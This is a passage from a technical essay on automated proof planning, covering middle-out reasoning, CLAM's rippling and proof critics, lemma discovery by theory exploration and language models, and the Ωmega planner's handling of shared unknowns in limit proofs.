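Bundy's remedy was middle-out reasoning, which postpones a difficult choice by putting a metavariable (a placeholder for an unknown expression) in its place. Suppose a planner has to find a number z for which z + x = s(y + x). The list of candidates (0, x, y, s(0) and so on) is endless, so the planner writes Z for the unknown number and carries on with the proof. The rule s(A) + B = s(A + B) applies to the left-hand side only if Z has the form s(Z′), where Z′ is a new unknown. The planner adopts that form, and the goal becomes s(Z′ + x) = s(y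 + x). The two sides match if Z′ is y, so the planner finds that z is s(y) without trying any wrong values.

A line of reasoning that contains a metavariable stands for all the lines that different choices would produce, and later steps gradually exclude the wrong choices. Researchers used this technique, middle-out reasoning, to choose forms of induction, construct lemmas and derive programs from descriptions of what they should do. Matching formulas that contain metavariables takes a lot of computation, but according to Bundy it takes far less than exploring each choice separately. He thought middle-out reasoning recovered a small part of the original dream and gave a significant advantage over systems like Horn's.

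It also loses the guarantee that rippling will end. In the example, the planner could have decided that Z′ is itself the successor of another unknown, and so on forever. And if the same metavariable appears in two subgoals, they are no longer independent, because a value that suits one may not suit the other. The Ωmega planner deals with such unknowns by collecting constraints on them.

### Proofs outside the search space

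CLAM searched quickly because its methods covered only common patterns of reasoning. But a hard theorem may need an uncommon pattern, or a familiar tactic in a situation that its preconditions exclude. Bundy cites the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorems as one that needed a new kind of reasoning. No arrangement of existing methods would have produced it, but a program that tries every sequence of basic inferences could in principle find it.

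In 1996, Bundy wrote that this incompleteness was not a serious limitation, and Cantu-Ortiz agreed. Both based their judgment on the kind of theorems people had designed the methods to prove, so their experience is weak evidence about theorems that are hard in a new way.

Bundy suggested several remedies. One is to make preconditions more general by removing those that only express a guess about when a step will help, though removing all of them may make the search too large again. Another is to use proof critics, which propose repairs when a method fails. Critics had helped CLAM prove some hard theorems by supplying missing lemmas and unusual forms of induction. But they too cover only the kinds of failure that their designers anticipated, so Bundy thought they only postponed the problem.

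To remove the limitation entirely, Bundy proposed a method of last resort that makes one random basic inference when nothing else applies. If all the other methods eventually stop, the planner could then reach any proof an exhaustive search could reach. He did not expect this to happen often, if at all, and reported no test of it. He also wondered whether a program could learn a new method from a proof it found by luck. To learn rippling this way, it would have to invent the concept of a wave front, which does not appear in the proofs themselves.

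The same limitation affected people who worked with the planner. In XBarnacle, an interactive version of CLAM, users could see which precondition had stopped a method, override it, or supply a missing lemma. This helped considerably, and it let users view a large proof in manageable pieces. But they had to learn terms such as "wave front" and "fertilisation", and they could not direct the program to a proof they had in mind if it lay outside the available methods and critics. Bundy thought the system could translate or explain most of the terms. To help users reach proofs outside the available methods, he recommended letting them make basic inferences themselves, but he did not know how to fit such steps into a plan, since they have no stated effects for the next method to build on.

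### Methods that fit their examples too closely

Designers usually wrote a method with a handful of theorems in mind. Bundy warned that they could be tempted to adjust the method until it worked on those theorems, and that this often produced a collection of narrow methods that failed on new problems. Designers could generalize a method whenever it failed. Bundy hoped this would eventually produce a few robust methods, but he acknowledged that a sceptic might expect the corrections to go on forever, each helping with only a few more theorems.

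In the hardware work, for example, Cantu-Ortiz extended a method to remember values it had already calculated, to save time on the Gordon computer. The version printed in his thesis applies to eight functions listed by name, all of which describe parts of that machine, such as its memory and program counter. Someone would have to edit the list before the method could do the same for another processor. Cantu-Ortiz also chose the order of the methods by experiment and used different orders for the adder and the arithmetic logic unit, because the planner could otherwise follow an endless branch. Richardson and Bundy, by contrast, reported that the order made little difference to whether CLAM found a proof, so the problem may be worse for large circuits than for standard theorems.

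The opposite mistake is to leave out a precondition. A method may work on all its original examples because they share a property that nobody wrote down, then go wrong on a problem without that property. Bundy compared this to telephone services that work separately but interfere with each other when combined. For example, one rule in his 1988 paper is that a sum is even if both numbers are even. The rule is logically valid, but a method based on it would reduce the true statement "x + x is even" to "x is even", which can't be proved because it is false for every odd x.

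To address methods that are too narrow, Bundy recommended testing the planner on large, varied sets of theorems from independent sources, recording how often it uses each method, and regularly merging and tidying up the methods. To address preconditions that are too strict or too loose, he recommended stating each method's preconditions and effects in formal logic and proving that the effects of earlier methods satisfy the preconditions of later ones. J. K. Gallagher had shown in 1993 that a program could do some of this reasoning.

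Such proofs would expose a method whose results do not meet the next method's preconditions. They would probably miss the mistake with x + x, because "x is even" may meet those preconditions and still be false. The tests on independent theorems would be more likely to catch it, but in 2002 these were mainly a recommendation for future work.

### Later systems and later views

Bundy concluded from his critique that the main benefit of proof planning was that a planner could leave difficult choices open and return to them when it had more information. He also concluded that planners needed to be combined with more exhaustive search, and that their designers had to keep correcting the drift towards specialised methods. He gave the highest priority to developing critics further.

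The Edinburgh group had meanwhile built a successor, λClam, which could reason more directly about functions and handle metavariables that stand for them. This made it easier to state methods clearly and to use middle-out reasoning. By 1999, no one had connected λClam to a prover, so it could produce plans but not checked proofs. IsaPlanner, which Lucas Dixon developed at Edinburgh, brought proof planning and rippling to the proof assistant Isabelle.

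People continued to write most of the methods. In 1988, Bundy wanted programs to learn new plans from example proofs, and some early research explored this. In his talk *Practical Proof Planning for Formal Methods*, from around the time of his critique, he still listed the automatic discovery of plans as a future challenge and suggested looking for them in large collections of existing proofs.

Rippling has outlasted the idea of completing a plan in advance. Walsh used it to find formulas for the sums of series, and he and several colleagues later applied it to theorems about limits. He was pleased to find it again in a 2019 paper by Bundy and others on proofs about software models, which used rippling both to guide proofs and to repair failed attempts. Walsh thinks automated reasoning researchers still make too little use of failure. Mathematicians, he says, spend most of their time failing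 to prove things, and they often learn from those failures how to find a proof or a counterexample.

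## Finding the missing lemma

Cantu-Ortiz had to give CLAM between two and six lemmas for each circuit. A missing lemma is a subproblem that the problem statement doesn't mention, so someone has to invent it. Researchers have tried to automate this by working out from a failed proof what was missing, or by collecting facts about the functions involved before attempting the proof.

### A theorem that is easier to prove in a stronger form

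The standard example has two programs that reverse a list. Write nil for the empty list, [h] for a list with the single element h, h::t for the list that starts with h and continues with the list t, and <> for joining two lists. Four rules define the programs:

- rev(nil) = nil
- rev(h::t) = rev(t) <> [h]
- qrev(nil, l) = l
- qrev(h::t, l) = qrev(t, h::l)

The first program, rev, reverses the rest of the list and then attaches the first element at the end. Each attachment goes through the whole reversed part again, so a list of 1,000 elements takes about half a million steps. The second, qrev, moves elements one at a time onto the front of a second list and takes about 1,000 steps for the same input. For example, qrev([1, 2, 3], nil) becomes qrev([2, 3], [1]), then qrev([3], [2, 1]), then qrev(nil, [3, 2, 1]), which is [3, 2, 1]. A programmer who replaces rev with qrev would like a proof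 that rev(k) = qrev(k, nil) for every list k.

Induction on lists works as it does for numbers. The base case is the empty list, and the step case goes from a list t to the longer list h::t. Here are the step cases for this theorem and for a more general one.

| | rev(k) = qrev(k, nil) | rev(k) <> l = qrev(k, l), for every l |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | rev(t) = qrev(t, nil) | rev(t) <> l = qrev(t, l), for every l |
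| Goal | rev(h::t) = qrev(h::t, nil) | rev(h::t) <> l = qrev(h::t, l) |
| After using the definitions | rev(t) <> [h] = qrev(t, [h]) | (rev(t) <> [h]) <> l = qrev(t, h::l) |
| After regrouping the left side | | rev(t) <> (h::l) = qrev(t, h::l) |
| Outcome | stuck | the hypothesis, with h::l in place of l |

The first proof gets stuck because the induction hypothesis covers only the case where qrev's second list is empty, and the goal has [h] there. Further inductions make things worse, because the second list grows to two elements, then three, and so on. In the general version, the hypothesis covers every second list, including h::l. Once the general theorem is proved, setting l to nil gives the original one. Bundy calls it paradoxical that the more specialised theorem is harder to prove. This happens because a stronger theorem also provides a stronger hypothesis to use in its own proof.

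### How a proof critic finds the generalisation

In *Productive use of failure in inductive proof*, Ireland and Bundy (1996) showed how proof critics could find missing lemmas by analysing how rippling fails. Each critic links one kind of failure to one kind of repair.

Rippling can move an added part of the goal into a position where the hypothesis has a variable, because the variable can stand for whatever ends up there. In the stuck proof, the definition of qrev would move h into the second list, but the hypothesis has nil in that position. CLAM therefore finds a rule that fits and still can't use it. The critic for this failure adds a variable where one was needed:

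1. It puts a new variable l into the second argument of qrev. It can't yet tell how l should appear there, so it writes G(l), where G is an unknown function. To balance the equation it also adds l on the left, inside another unknown function F. The new conjecture is F(rev(k), l) = qrev(k, G(l)).
2. CLAM starts an induction on k. The definitions turn the goal into F(rev(t) <> [h], l) = qrev(t, h::G(l)).
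3. The rule for regrouping joined lists, (X <> Y) <> Z = X <> (Y <> Z), applies to the left side only if F joins its first argument to something. CLAM adopts that form, and the left side becomes rev(t) <> (h::…), where the dots stand for an expression that is still unknown.
4. The goal matches the hypothesis if the unknown expression is l and G(l) is also just l. The conjecture is now rev(k) <> l = qrev(k, l).

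This is also middle-out reasoning, because CLAM works out what the theorem is while proving it. The method succeeds only because the regrouping rule, itself a lemma, is already available.

A proof can also stop because no available rule fits, in which case the critic invents one. *The Automation of Proof by Mathematical Induction* (Bundy, 1999) gives the example of moving elements from the front of a list to the back. If <> joins two lists, moving as many elements of l <> k as l contains gives k <> l. The proof stops at an expression containing (t <> k) <> [h]. The critic then proposes a rule with left side (X <> Y) <> Z and right side X <> F(Y, Z), where F is again unknown. Trying to prove this rule reveals that F is <>, so the missing lemma is the regrouping rule (X <> Y) <> Z = X <> (Y <> Z).

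Bundy points out that a program can detect a failure of this kind only if it has a strong expectation of how the proof should go. A worker who reports only "I couldn't do it" gives others little to act on, which was often a problem in Ought's relay. CLAM could do better because rippling has a short list of conditions, and which condition failed indicates how to repair the proof.

### Why lemmas are hard to find in principle

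In logic, the cut rule describes the use of a lemma. To prove a goal from some assumptions, one may prove any statement from those assumptions and then prove the goal with that statement as an extra assumption. This split is always sound, but it is hard to make useful because the rule allows any of infinitely many statements. *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), which uses the same list-reversal example, lists three conditions for a good choice. The lemma must help to prove the theorem, be provable, and be easier to prove than the theorem. Using the theorem as its own lemma would meet the first condition but not the third.

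In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that the cut rule, which lets a proof use lemmas, is unnecessary in pure logic. Any theorem that can be proved with lemmas also has a proof in which every statement is a piece of the theorem or its assumptions, possibly with particular values filled in. A prover could therefore use only those pieces and never have to invent a lemma, but the proof may be much longer.

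George Boolos gave a concrete example in his 1984 paper "Don't Eliminate Cut". In a version of it, the number 1 is "lucky", and if x is lucky, so is x + 1. The task is to prove that 1 doubled 128 times is lucky, using only these assumptions, the fact that doubling x gives x + x, and the rule for regrouping sums. The number is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Without lemmas, the proof has to apply the second assumption to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on. At a trillion steps a second, this would take about 10^19 years.

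With lemmas, the proof fits on a page. Call x "strong" if x is lucky and adding x to any lucky number gives another lucky number. The assumptions say directly that 1 is strong. Doubling a strong number x always gives another strong number, because adding x + x is the same as adding x twice. It follows that doubling twice also gives a strong number, then doubling four times, then eight, and seven of these short lemmas are enough to reach doubling 128 times. The idea of a strong number does not appear in the theorem or the assumptions, so a prover restricted to pieces of them could not use it.

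The gap can be even larger. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently described families of theorems whose proofs with lemmas grow modestly with a number n. Without lemmas, their shortest proofs grow like a tower of n twos (2^2^2…). A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits.

With induction, even unlimited steps may not be enough. Bundy cites a 1965 result by Georg Kreisel that Gentzen's theorem fails for theories with induction, so a proof may need a lemma that is not a piece of the goal. For example, the general theorem about qrev has an extra variable and uses <>, which the original theorem doesn't mention. Bundy adds that the problem arises even for quite simple theorems, and that switching to another formal system only disguises it.

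These results bear on which sub-questions a worker in factored cognition may ask. If workers may only pass on pieces of the question they received, a tree can in principle still prove every theorem of pure logic, but some short proofs become impossibly large. In theories with induction, the tree may be unable to prove some theorems at all. Letting workers ask anything removes these limits, but someone then has to think of the right question.

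### What a tree of workers loses by not sharing results

Even when workers have the right lemmas, they may have to prove them again and again. Suppose a problem involves 50 results, of which the first two are easy and each later one follows from the two before it. A team that keeps a shared record needs 50 tasks. In a tree where workers can't look up earlier answers, the worker on result 50 asks for results 49 and 48. The worker on result 49 asks for result 48 again, and for result 47, which the worker on result 48 also needs. Altogether the tree needs 25,172,538,049 tasks.

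Sometimes no way of splitting the problem in the permitted form avoids this. The clearest proof concerns resolution, a method that many automated provers use. Its statements, called clauses, are lists of alternatives such as "A or B". From "A or B" and "not A or C", a prover may derive "B or C". To show that a set of clauses is contradictory, it derives the empty clause. A proof is tree-like if it derives a clause again each time it uses that clause. In a 2004 paper, Eli Ben-Sasson, Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson constructed contradictory sets of clauses of size n that have ordinary proofs of size proportional to n, but whose smallest tree-like proofs have size exponential in n / log n.

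Suppose each worker receives a clause to derive, names two clauses that yield it, and passes each of those to a new worker. The finished tree of tasks is a tree-like resolution proof, so on these problems it needs exponentially many tasks even if every worker chooses the best possible split. A team with a shared list of derived clauses needs only about n tasks.

The result measures the number of tasks, not the time needed to finish them. A tree is no deeper than the shared proof it comes from, so unlimited copies working in parallel would finish the tree as soon as the shared proof. The result also concerns specially constructed problems and doesn't show how often ordinary ones behave this way.

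The third limit is on how much workers can say to each other. In the example with 50 results, the first worker could ask one helper for results 49 and 48 together. That helper could ask for results 48 and 47 together, and so on, which brings the number of tasks down to 49. Jan Krajíček showed that something similar works in general for Frege systems, the ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic. A tree-like Frege proof can carry along a single long statement that combines everything proved so far, so it need be only polynomially longer than a shared proof. In resolution, a clause can't express such a combination. The exponential loss therefore comes from combining short messages with the lack of a shared record. Allowing long messages removes the loss, but then some workers have to read nearly everything, which factored cognition was supposed to avoid.

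A shared table of questions and answers is the more natural solution. In Christiano's ideal HCH, the same question always gets the same answer, so looking answers up would change only the amount of work. Real workers make mistakes, and a wrong answer in the table would reach everyone who looks it up. Proof assistants can share lemmas safely because they check each one before anyone relies on it.

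This repetition occurs in practice. In *Best-First Rippling*, Johansson, Bundy and Dixon (2006) found that their planner often conjectured and proved the same lemma several times because different branches of the search got stuck in the same place. They changed the search to delay steps waiting for the same lemma until it was available. Twenty years later, *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* still reports that its prover repeatedly produces a lemma and its proofs when one conjecture depends on another.

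### Lemmas suggested by a failure

The oldest technique is to replace a repeated expression with a variable. Johansson's 2019 survey, *Lemma Discovery for Induction*, illustrates it with a program that sorts a list by inserting its elements one at a time into a sorted list. The proof that the result is always sorted gets stuck at this goal: if insertionSort(xs) is sorted, then inserting x into insertionSort(xs) gives a sorted list. Replacing insertionSort(xs) with a variable gives the lemma that inserting an element into any sorted list leaves it sorted. This lemma is exactly what the proof needs, and it no longer mentions insertionSort.

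The technique can also produce false statements. Bundy's example is l <> (l <> l) = (l <> l) <> l, which induction can't prove directly because l appears in too many places. Replacing four of the l's with a new variable k gives l <> (k <> k) = (l <> k) <> k, which is true and easy to prove. Replacing one fewer can give l <> (l <> k) = (l <> k) <> k, which is false. In 1999 nobody had a rule that always made the right choice first. According to Johansson, Boyer and Moore's prover produced useless or false conjectures too often, and its successors came to rely on users for lemmas. Later systems test each conjecture on examples before trying to prove it.

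Walsh (1996), in *A Divergence Critic for Inductive Proof*, found another use for failure. Some provers never get stuck, but keep starting new inductions for ever. His critic looks for a pattern in the goals they produce. In one example, the theorem is that doubling a number gives n + n, and s(x) again means the number after x. The prover Spike generates these goals:

- s(x + x) = s(x) + x
- s(s(x + x)) = s(s(x)) + x
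- s(s(s(x + x))) = s(s(s(x))) + x

Each line has one more s on both sides. On the right, the extra s's pile up inside the sum because Spike has no rule for moving them out. The critic therefore proposes the lemma s(x) + y = s(x + y), which Spike can prove and then use to finish the original proof. Three goals in a row were usually enough to recognise a pattern reliably. This kind of critic examines only the sequence of goals, so it doesn't depend on how the prover works. When Walsh gave it output from Boyer and Moore's prover Nqthm on the theorem x × y = y × x, it proposed the lemma that Nqthm needed.

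Walsh tested the critic on 30 theorems for which Spike's proof attempts diverged. With its help, Spike proved 29 of them from the definitions alone, while Nqthm without lemmas failed on 19. This is strong evidence that a pattern of failure can contain enough information to find the lemma. Walsh chose the 30 to represent cases where the critic can identify the cause, so the result is not a success rate for theorems in general. He also listed four theorems on which the critic failed, mainly because several patterns overlapped or because it could find only the left side of the lemma.

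A later test shows how much the choice of theorems matters. In *Dynamic Rippling, Middle-Out Reasoning and Lemma Discovery* (2010), Johansson, Dixon and Bundy reported on a new version of the critic that invents missing rules, built for IsaPlanner. The critic applied to only six of the 793 theorems about lists and arithmetic they examined from existing collections. They added examples from earlier papers and some of their own, which brought the number to 18. The critic worked out a complete lemma for 11 of these.

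The more elaborate critic was rarely needed because a much simpler technique usually worked. For example, suppose a prover is trying to prove a + b = b + a by induction, with only the definition s(x) + y = s(x + y) available. The step case is s(a) + b = b + s(a), which the definition turns into s(a + b) = b + s(a). Rippling is now blocked, but the prover can still use the induction hypothesis to replace a + b with b + a. That leaves the missing lemma, s(b + a) = b + s(a), which the prover can prove by a separate induction. Johansson and colleagues found that this technique took less than a second on average, compared with up to 137 seconds for the critic.

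Part of that time goes to searching, because unknown functions can match almost anything. In *Proof Critics for IsaPlanner*, Johansson, Dixon and Bundy describe a blocked proof about reversing lists. The critic first has to choose which part of the goal to unblock, then tries a lemma whose right side contains two unknown functions, each of which may depend on every variable in the goal. The researchers restricted which rules the planner could match against these unknowns, but found that the search could still be large.

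### Lemmas found by exploring the theory

Theory exploration starts from a set of functions rather than a particular theorem. The program generates statements about the functions, discards those that fail on examples, and tries to prove the rest. The proved statements form a library it can use when someone gives it a theorem to prove.

IsaCoSy, the first such system designed for induction, generated only statements that it could not simplify using what it had already proved. Johansson and colleagues used 12 of the 18 theorems to compare its library with the lemmas the elaborate critic invented. The critic found complete lemmas for nine, but IsaPlanner could prove only four of those lemmas automatically. With IsaCoSy's library and the simpler technique, IsaPlanner proved eight of the 12 theorems.

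One of the theorems was that x + x is always even. The critic proposed the lemma x + s(x) = s(x + x), but IsaPlanner couldn't prove it. IsaCoSy had already found x + s(y) = s(x + y), which is more general and easier to prove. As with the reversed lists, a lemma tailored to the goal can be harder to prove than one found without considering it. However, building the library through exploration could take several hours, although this had to be done only once, and many of the lemmas were irrelevant to any particular theorem.

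A later program, QuickSpec, made generating conjectures much faster. It builds all expressions up to a certain size, puts them in one group, and splits the group whenever their values differ on random inputs. For instance, xs, rev(xs), rev(rev(xs)) and xs <> nil start together. On the list [1, 2], rev(xs) gives [2, 1] and the others give [1, 2], so rev(xs) gets its own group. If the other three still agree after many tests, QuickSpec conjectures that rev(rev(xs)) = xs and xs <> nil = xs. This is much less work than testing equations one by one, since 1,000 expressions can form 499,500 pairs.

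HipSpec adds a simple inductive prover to QuickSpec. According to Johansson, it proved most of the difficult theorems in the collection that Ireland and Bundy used for their critics. These included the example about moving elements to the back of a list, and exploration found every lemma. She concludes that the critics based on rippling are now largely obsolete, because most provers have abandoned rippling for more general methods and exploration can find the same lemmas.

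This success depends on the lemmas being small. Exploration usually works for expressions of up to about seven to nine symbols on each side of an equation, and the number of candidates grows quickly with more symbols or more functions. Lemmas with conditions are also difficult, because random inputs seldom satisfy the conditions. If a lemma applies only to sorted lists, a random list of ten different numbers has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of being a suitable test. A failed proof can help by showing which functions matter. *Hipster* (2014), which describes a version of HipSpec for Isabelle, suggests that starting from stuck proofs would reduce the amount of theory to explore.

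In *Lemma Discovery and Strategies for Automated Induction*, Einarsdóttir, Hajdu and colleagues (2024) gave Vampire, a leading automated prover, lemmas conjectured by QuickSpec, and it proved 40% more benchmark problems. Training it to schedule its search strategies better raised the number by 130%, and doing both raised it by 183%. The lemmas therefore added 23% to what the better-trained prover could do (283 problems against 230 for every 100 proved originally). With both changes, Vampire proved more of the problems than HipSpec or CVC4, another strong inductive prover. On these benchmarks, then, many failures that look like missing lemmas are failures of search, but some remain when the search improves.

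### Language models as sources of conjectures

A mathematician who meets a new operation will usually ask whether the familiar laws hold for it. Alhessi, First and colleagues (2025), in *Lemmanaid*, trained language models to make this kind of analogy. The model receives some functions with their types or definitions, and outputs a template, which is a lemma with holes in place of the functions. The template for regrouping is

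H(x, H(y, z)) = H(H(x, y), z).

An ordinary program then fills the holes with every function that fits. The result is true if H is addition or joining lists, but false if H is subtraction, since 8 − (3 − 2) is 7 and (8 − 3) − 2 is 3. Isabelle's counterexample checker can easily reject false results like this. The division of labour makes sense because the model only has to suggest a plausible shape, while the program can try every combination without forgetting any or inventing functions that don't exist.

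Alhessi and colleagues measured how many human-written lemmas the system could rediscover. With a 6.7-billion-parameter model, it found 50% of the test lemmas from Isabelle's main library and 28% of those from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection of users' work. Combining two versions raised these figures to 55% and 34%. On a formal theory of octonions, it found 79%, compared with 62% for a language model that wrote whole lemmas and 23% for the best purely symbolic tool. The models were small even for 2025, because the researchers could not afford to test larger ones, so current models would probably do considerably better.

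These scores can't be compared directly with those of Walsh or of Einarsdóttir's group, who counted completed proofs. A lemma that a person thought worth writing down is probably useful for something, but the test did not measure whether it helped anyone prove a theorem. The researchers describe the list of functions in a lemma as the minimal context needed to recover it, but someone with a stuck proof may not know which functions the missing lemma should relate. In the list-reversal example, part of the discovery was that the lemma should mention <>.

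Language models can also propose lemmas for a particular theorem. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (2026) reports that when a model is simply asked for lemmas that would help a solver, some of its answers are well formed but contradict the definitions. Such a lemma appears to work, because everything follows from a contradiction. If a model proposed that rev(k) = k for every list, a prover could derive [2, 1] = [1, 2] and from that any theorem at all. A program that tested only whether a lemma helps would therefore rate some false lemmas as highly as the best true ones. Testing the rev lemma on a few lists would show that it is false, and a proof assistant would not accept the theorem until someone had proved the lemma. When the lemma is a claim about a company's contracts or the safety of an AI system, there may be no such test, and a reviewer who checks only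 that the conclusion follows from the claims would miss the problem.

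## The Ωmega system: subgoals that share an unknown

Subgoals in a proof can depend on each other if they share a metavariable. In *Computer supported mathematics with ΩMEGA*, Siekmann, Benzmüller and Autexier (2006) describe shared metavariables as the source of dependencies between open goals in Ωmega, which their group at Saarland University had been building since the mid-1980s.

Ωmega used knowledge-based proof planning. Its designers wrote proof methods for particular fields of mathematics, added control rules for choosing what to try next, and let the planner call outside programs such as computer algebra systems. Some methods included guesswork, so a finished plan could be wrong. To verify a plan, the system had to expand it into basic inferences and check them. If the expansion failed somewhere, the affected goals became open again and the planner had to find another way to prove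 them.

### One ε and one δ for two functions

The group's most influential test was a set of theorems about limits, some of which Woody Bledsoe had proposed in 1990 as a challenge for automated provers. A function f has the limit L at a point a if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − L| < ε for every x other than a that is within δ of a. One of the simplest theorems is that if f has the limit L1 and g has the limit L2, then f + g has the limit L1 + L2.

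To prove it, one has to find a δ that works for any given ε. The error of the sum is the sum of two errors:

(f(x) + g(x)) − (L1 + L2) = (f(x) − L1) + (g(x) − L2).

This suggests a subgoal for each function. The assumption about f gives a distance δ1 for any allowance ε1, and the assumption about g gives a δ2 for any ε2.

| | Subgoal for f | Subgoal for g | Condition for joining them |
|---|---|---|---|
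| Error allowed | less than ε1 | less than ε2 | ε1 + ε2 ≤ ε |
| Distance of x from a | less than δ1 | less than δ2 | δ ≤ δ1 and δ ≤ δ2 |

*Proof Planning Limit Problems with Multiple Strategies* (Meier and Melis, 2004) describes how Ωmega finds the proof. Like CLAM in middle-out reasoning, the planner starts with metavariables in place of δ, ε1 and ε2. When a subgoal is a simple inequality about them, such as δ ≤ δ1, the planner passes it to a constraint solver called CoSIE. If the inequality is consistent with those already collected, CoSIE stores it and the planner treats the subgoal as closed.

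The planner first has to break up more complicated inequalities. Its main method came from an earlier program by Bledsoe and two colleagues. It writes the error as k × A + l, where A is a quantity that already has a bound, and allows each term half of ε. Here A is f(x) − L1, k is 1 and l is g(x) − L2. (For a product of two functions k is not 1, so the method also introduces an unknown bound on k.) The planner therefore requires ε1 ≤ ε/2 and ε2 ≤ ε/2, which is stricter than ε1 + ε2 ≤ ε but gives each subgoal its own limit. Once all the subgoals are closed, the solver sets ε1 and ε2 to ε/2 and δ to the smaller of δ1 and δ2, as textbooks do.

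The two halves of ε are fixed allowances, like the friends' separate budgets for transport and a room. This split can't fail the way theirs did, because the assumptions guarantee a suitable distance for every positive allowance. But the planner can't divide δ between the subgoals, because both functions must use the same δ.

### Choosing too early or too late

Suppose f(x) = 2x and g(x) = 10x, which both have the limit 0 at 0. If ε is 1 and each error must stay below 0.5, then f requires |x| < 0.25 and g requires |x| < 0.05. A planner that finished the subgoal for f first and set δ to 0.25 could not prove the subgoal for g, because g(0.2) is 2. It would have to undo its choice of δ, even though that choice works for f. Setting ε1, the bound on f's error, to 1 would be worse, since g's error would then have to be less than 0, which no δ can achieve.

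Ωmega's first planner for these problems, PLAN, avoided such mistakes by choosing no values until it had closed every subgoal. But waiting could prevent it from closing a subgoal. One textbook exercise is to show that if f(z) approaches L as z approaches c, then f(x + c) approaches L as x approaches 0. To use the assumption, the planner has to match f(z) with f(x + c), which forces z to be x + c. PLAN recorded this as a constraint but left z in the remaining goals. One of them was to derive |z − c| < δ1 from |x| < δ. None of PLAN's methods applied, because the goal didn't show that z − c equals x. With x + c in place of z, the goal simplifies to |x| < δ1, which only requires δ ≤ δ1.

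Its successor, MULTI, has separate strategies for adding proof steps, choosing values and backtracking. Each strategy signals when it is applicable, and control rules decide which one runs next. Meier and Melis use these rules to fill in a value as soon as the constraints leave only one possibility, and otherwise to wait until the end. This seems a good rule for shared unknowns in general, because filling in a forced value excludes nothing the constraints still allowed and may give other subgoals the information they need.

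### What the planners could prove

In *Progress in Proof Planning*, Melis (1997) reports automatically generated proof plans for theorems about the limits of sums, differences and products, and for several theorems about continuous functions. This was an advance on general-purpose provers. Otter, a leading one, could prove a simple version of the theorem about sums, but only with settings tailored to it, and such programs could not prove the theorem about products.

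The planner succeeded largely because people had built in knowledge of how proofs about limits usually go. Without control rules, it failed to prove even the theorem about sums, although someone experienced in proof planning had ranked its methods. With the rules, it proved the theorem about sums after 216 attempts to match a method to a goal and the theorem about products after 336, without backtracking in either proof. Melis acknowledges that designing the methods and rules took a good deal of work and understanding of the subject. These results show that a planner can coordinate subgoals well in a familiar field, but they are much weaker evidence that it could find a good way to split up a problem in a new one.

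MULTI solved everything that PLAN could, and it could also use certain failures to revise a proof. One example is the theorem that a function with a derivative at a is continuous there. The assumption concerns the slope (f(x) − f(a)) / (x − a), so the planner can use it only if x differs from a. MULTI proves the main goal from the assumption but can't prove the remaining condition, x ≠ a. It then goes back and splits the main goal into two cases. For x ≠ a, it reuses the proof it already has. For x = a, the error f(x) − f(a) is 0.

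Melis's 1997 report had already listed this theorem among the successes. But its definition of a limit leaves out the condition that x differs from a, which is probably why the earlier planner needed no second case.

MULTI can also propose a missing equation. In the converse of the exercise about f(x + c), it has to match f(x + c) with f(z), where x is now the unknown. The match fails, but it would succeed if x + c equaled z. The solver finds this equation consistent with the other constraints, so MULTI adopts it as a lemma and sets x to z − c. As with CLAM's critics, the way a step fails indicates what is missing.

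### Every subgoal closed, but no value that fits

Another problem is to show that 1/x approaches 1/c as x approaches c, for c > 0. The error is |c − x| / |x × c|. Ωmega's method for fractions introduces an unknown m and replaces the goal with three inequalities: m > 0, |x × c| > m and |c − x| < m × ε. If all three hold, the error is less than ε, so the split is sound. MULTI passed the inequalities to the solver, which found no contradiction and accepted them. This closed every subgoal, but the solver could not produce a value for m.

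Together the inequalities require m to lie between |c − x| / ε and |x × c|. Take c = 1 and ε = 0.1. For x = 1.01, m can be anything between 0.1 and 1.01. For x = 1.5, m would have to be more than 5 and less than 1.5. δ is meant to exclude values of x like 1.5, but no constraint connected δ with ε. The solver had checked only that the inequalities did not contradict each other, but the theorem requires them to hold for every x within δ of c.

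MULTI responded by reopening two of the subgoals and breaking them into smaller inequalities that did connect δ with ε. The new constraints had a solution, but CoSIE could not find it, because the upper bound on δ depended on m and the lower bound on m depended on δ. (A person can solve the original problem by setting m to c²/2 and δ to the smaller of c/2 and ε × c²/2.) According to Meier and Melis, CoSIE failed in the same way on all the limit problems that needed this treatment of fractions, including the theorem about the derivative of a sum.

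Collecting constraints therefore postpones the difficulty of combining the parts but doesn't remove it. The solver has to find values that satisfy all the subgoals at once, which can be harder than solving any one of them. The final check is also essential, because without it a list of closed subgoals would have looked like a finished proof.

### Fixing the middle of a proof first

In *Island Planning and Refinement*, Melis (1996) proposed that a planner could first choose a few intermediate steps, called islands, and fill the gaps between them later. The planner finds an island by solving a simplified version of the problem, much as an abstraction planner finds an outline.

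Her example, from an algebra textbook, has three maps. The first, φ1, takes a set S onto a set T, so every element of T is φ1(y) for some y in S. The second, φ2, takes S to another set. Both respect an operation f, meaning φ1(f·y) = f·φ1(y) and φ2(f·y) = f·φ2(y). The third map, Φ, takes φ1(y) to φ2(y) for every y. The task is to show that Φ respects f too, that is, Φ(f·a) = f·Φ(a) for every a in T.

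The planner ignores everything except the position of f, which has to move from inside a map to outside it. The known fact φ2(f·Y) = f·φ2(Y) makes exactly this move, so it becomes the island, with Y as a metavariable. That leaves two gaps:

- To get from f·φ2(Y) to f·Φ(a), the planner replaces φ2(Y) with Φ(φ1(Y)). This is Φ(a) if φ1(Y) = a, and some Y satisfies that because φ1 reaches all of T.
- To get from Φ(f·a) to φ2(f·Y), it replaces φ2(f·Y) with Φ(φ1(f·Y)), then with Φ(f·φ1(Y)). This is Φ(f·a), again because φ1(Y) = a.

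Each gap is only a few steps long, but both have to use the same Y. If separate workers filled them with different elements of S, each worker's steps could be correct and the proof would still have a break in the middle. The gaps are not independent, just as the two taxi rides are not when both have to be paid for from one traveller's money. In Melis's scheme, a constraint solver gradually narrows down what the metavariable can be. The report gives only this example and no experimental results.

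In a later case study, people chose the islands themselves. *Irrationality of √2* (Benzmüller, Fiedler and colleagues, 2002) was part of a comparison of fifteen theorem-proving systems on the theorem that √2 is not a ratio of whole numbers. The usual proof supposes that √2 = p/q, where p and q have no common divisor greater than 1. Then 2q² = p², so p is even and equals 2m for some m. This gives q² = 2m², so q is even too, which contradicts the assumption.

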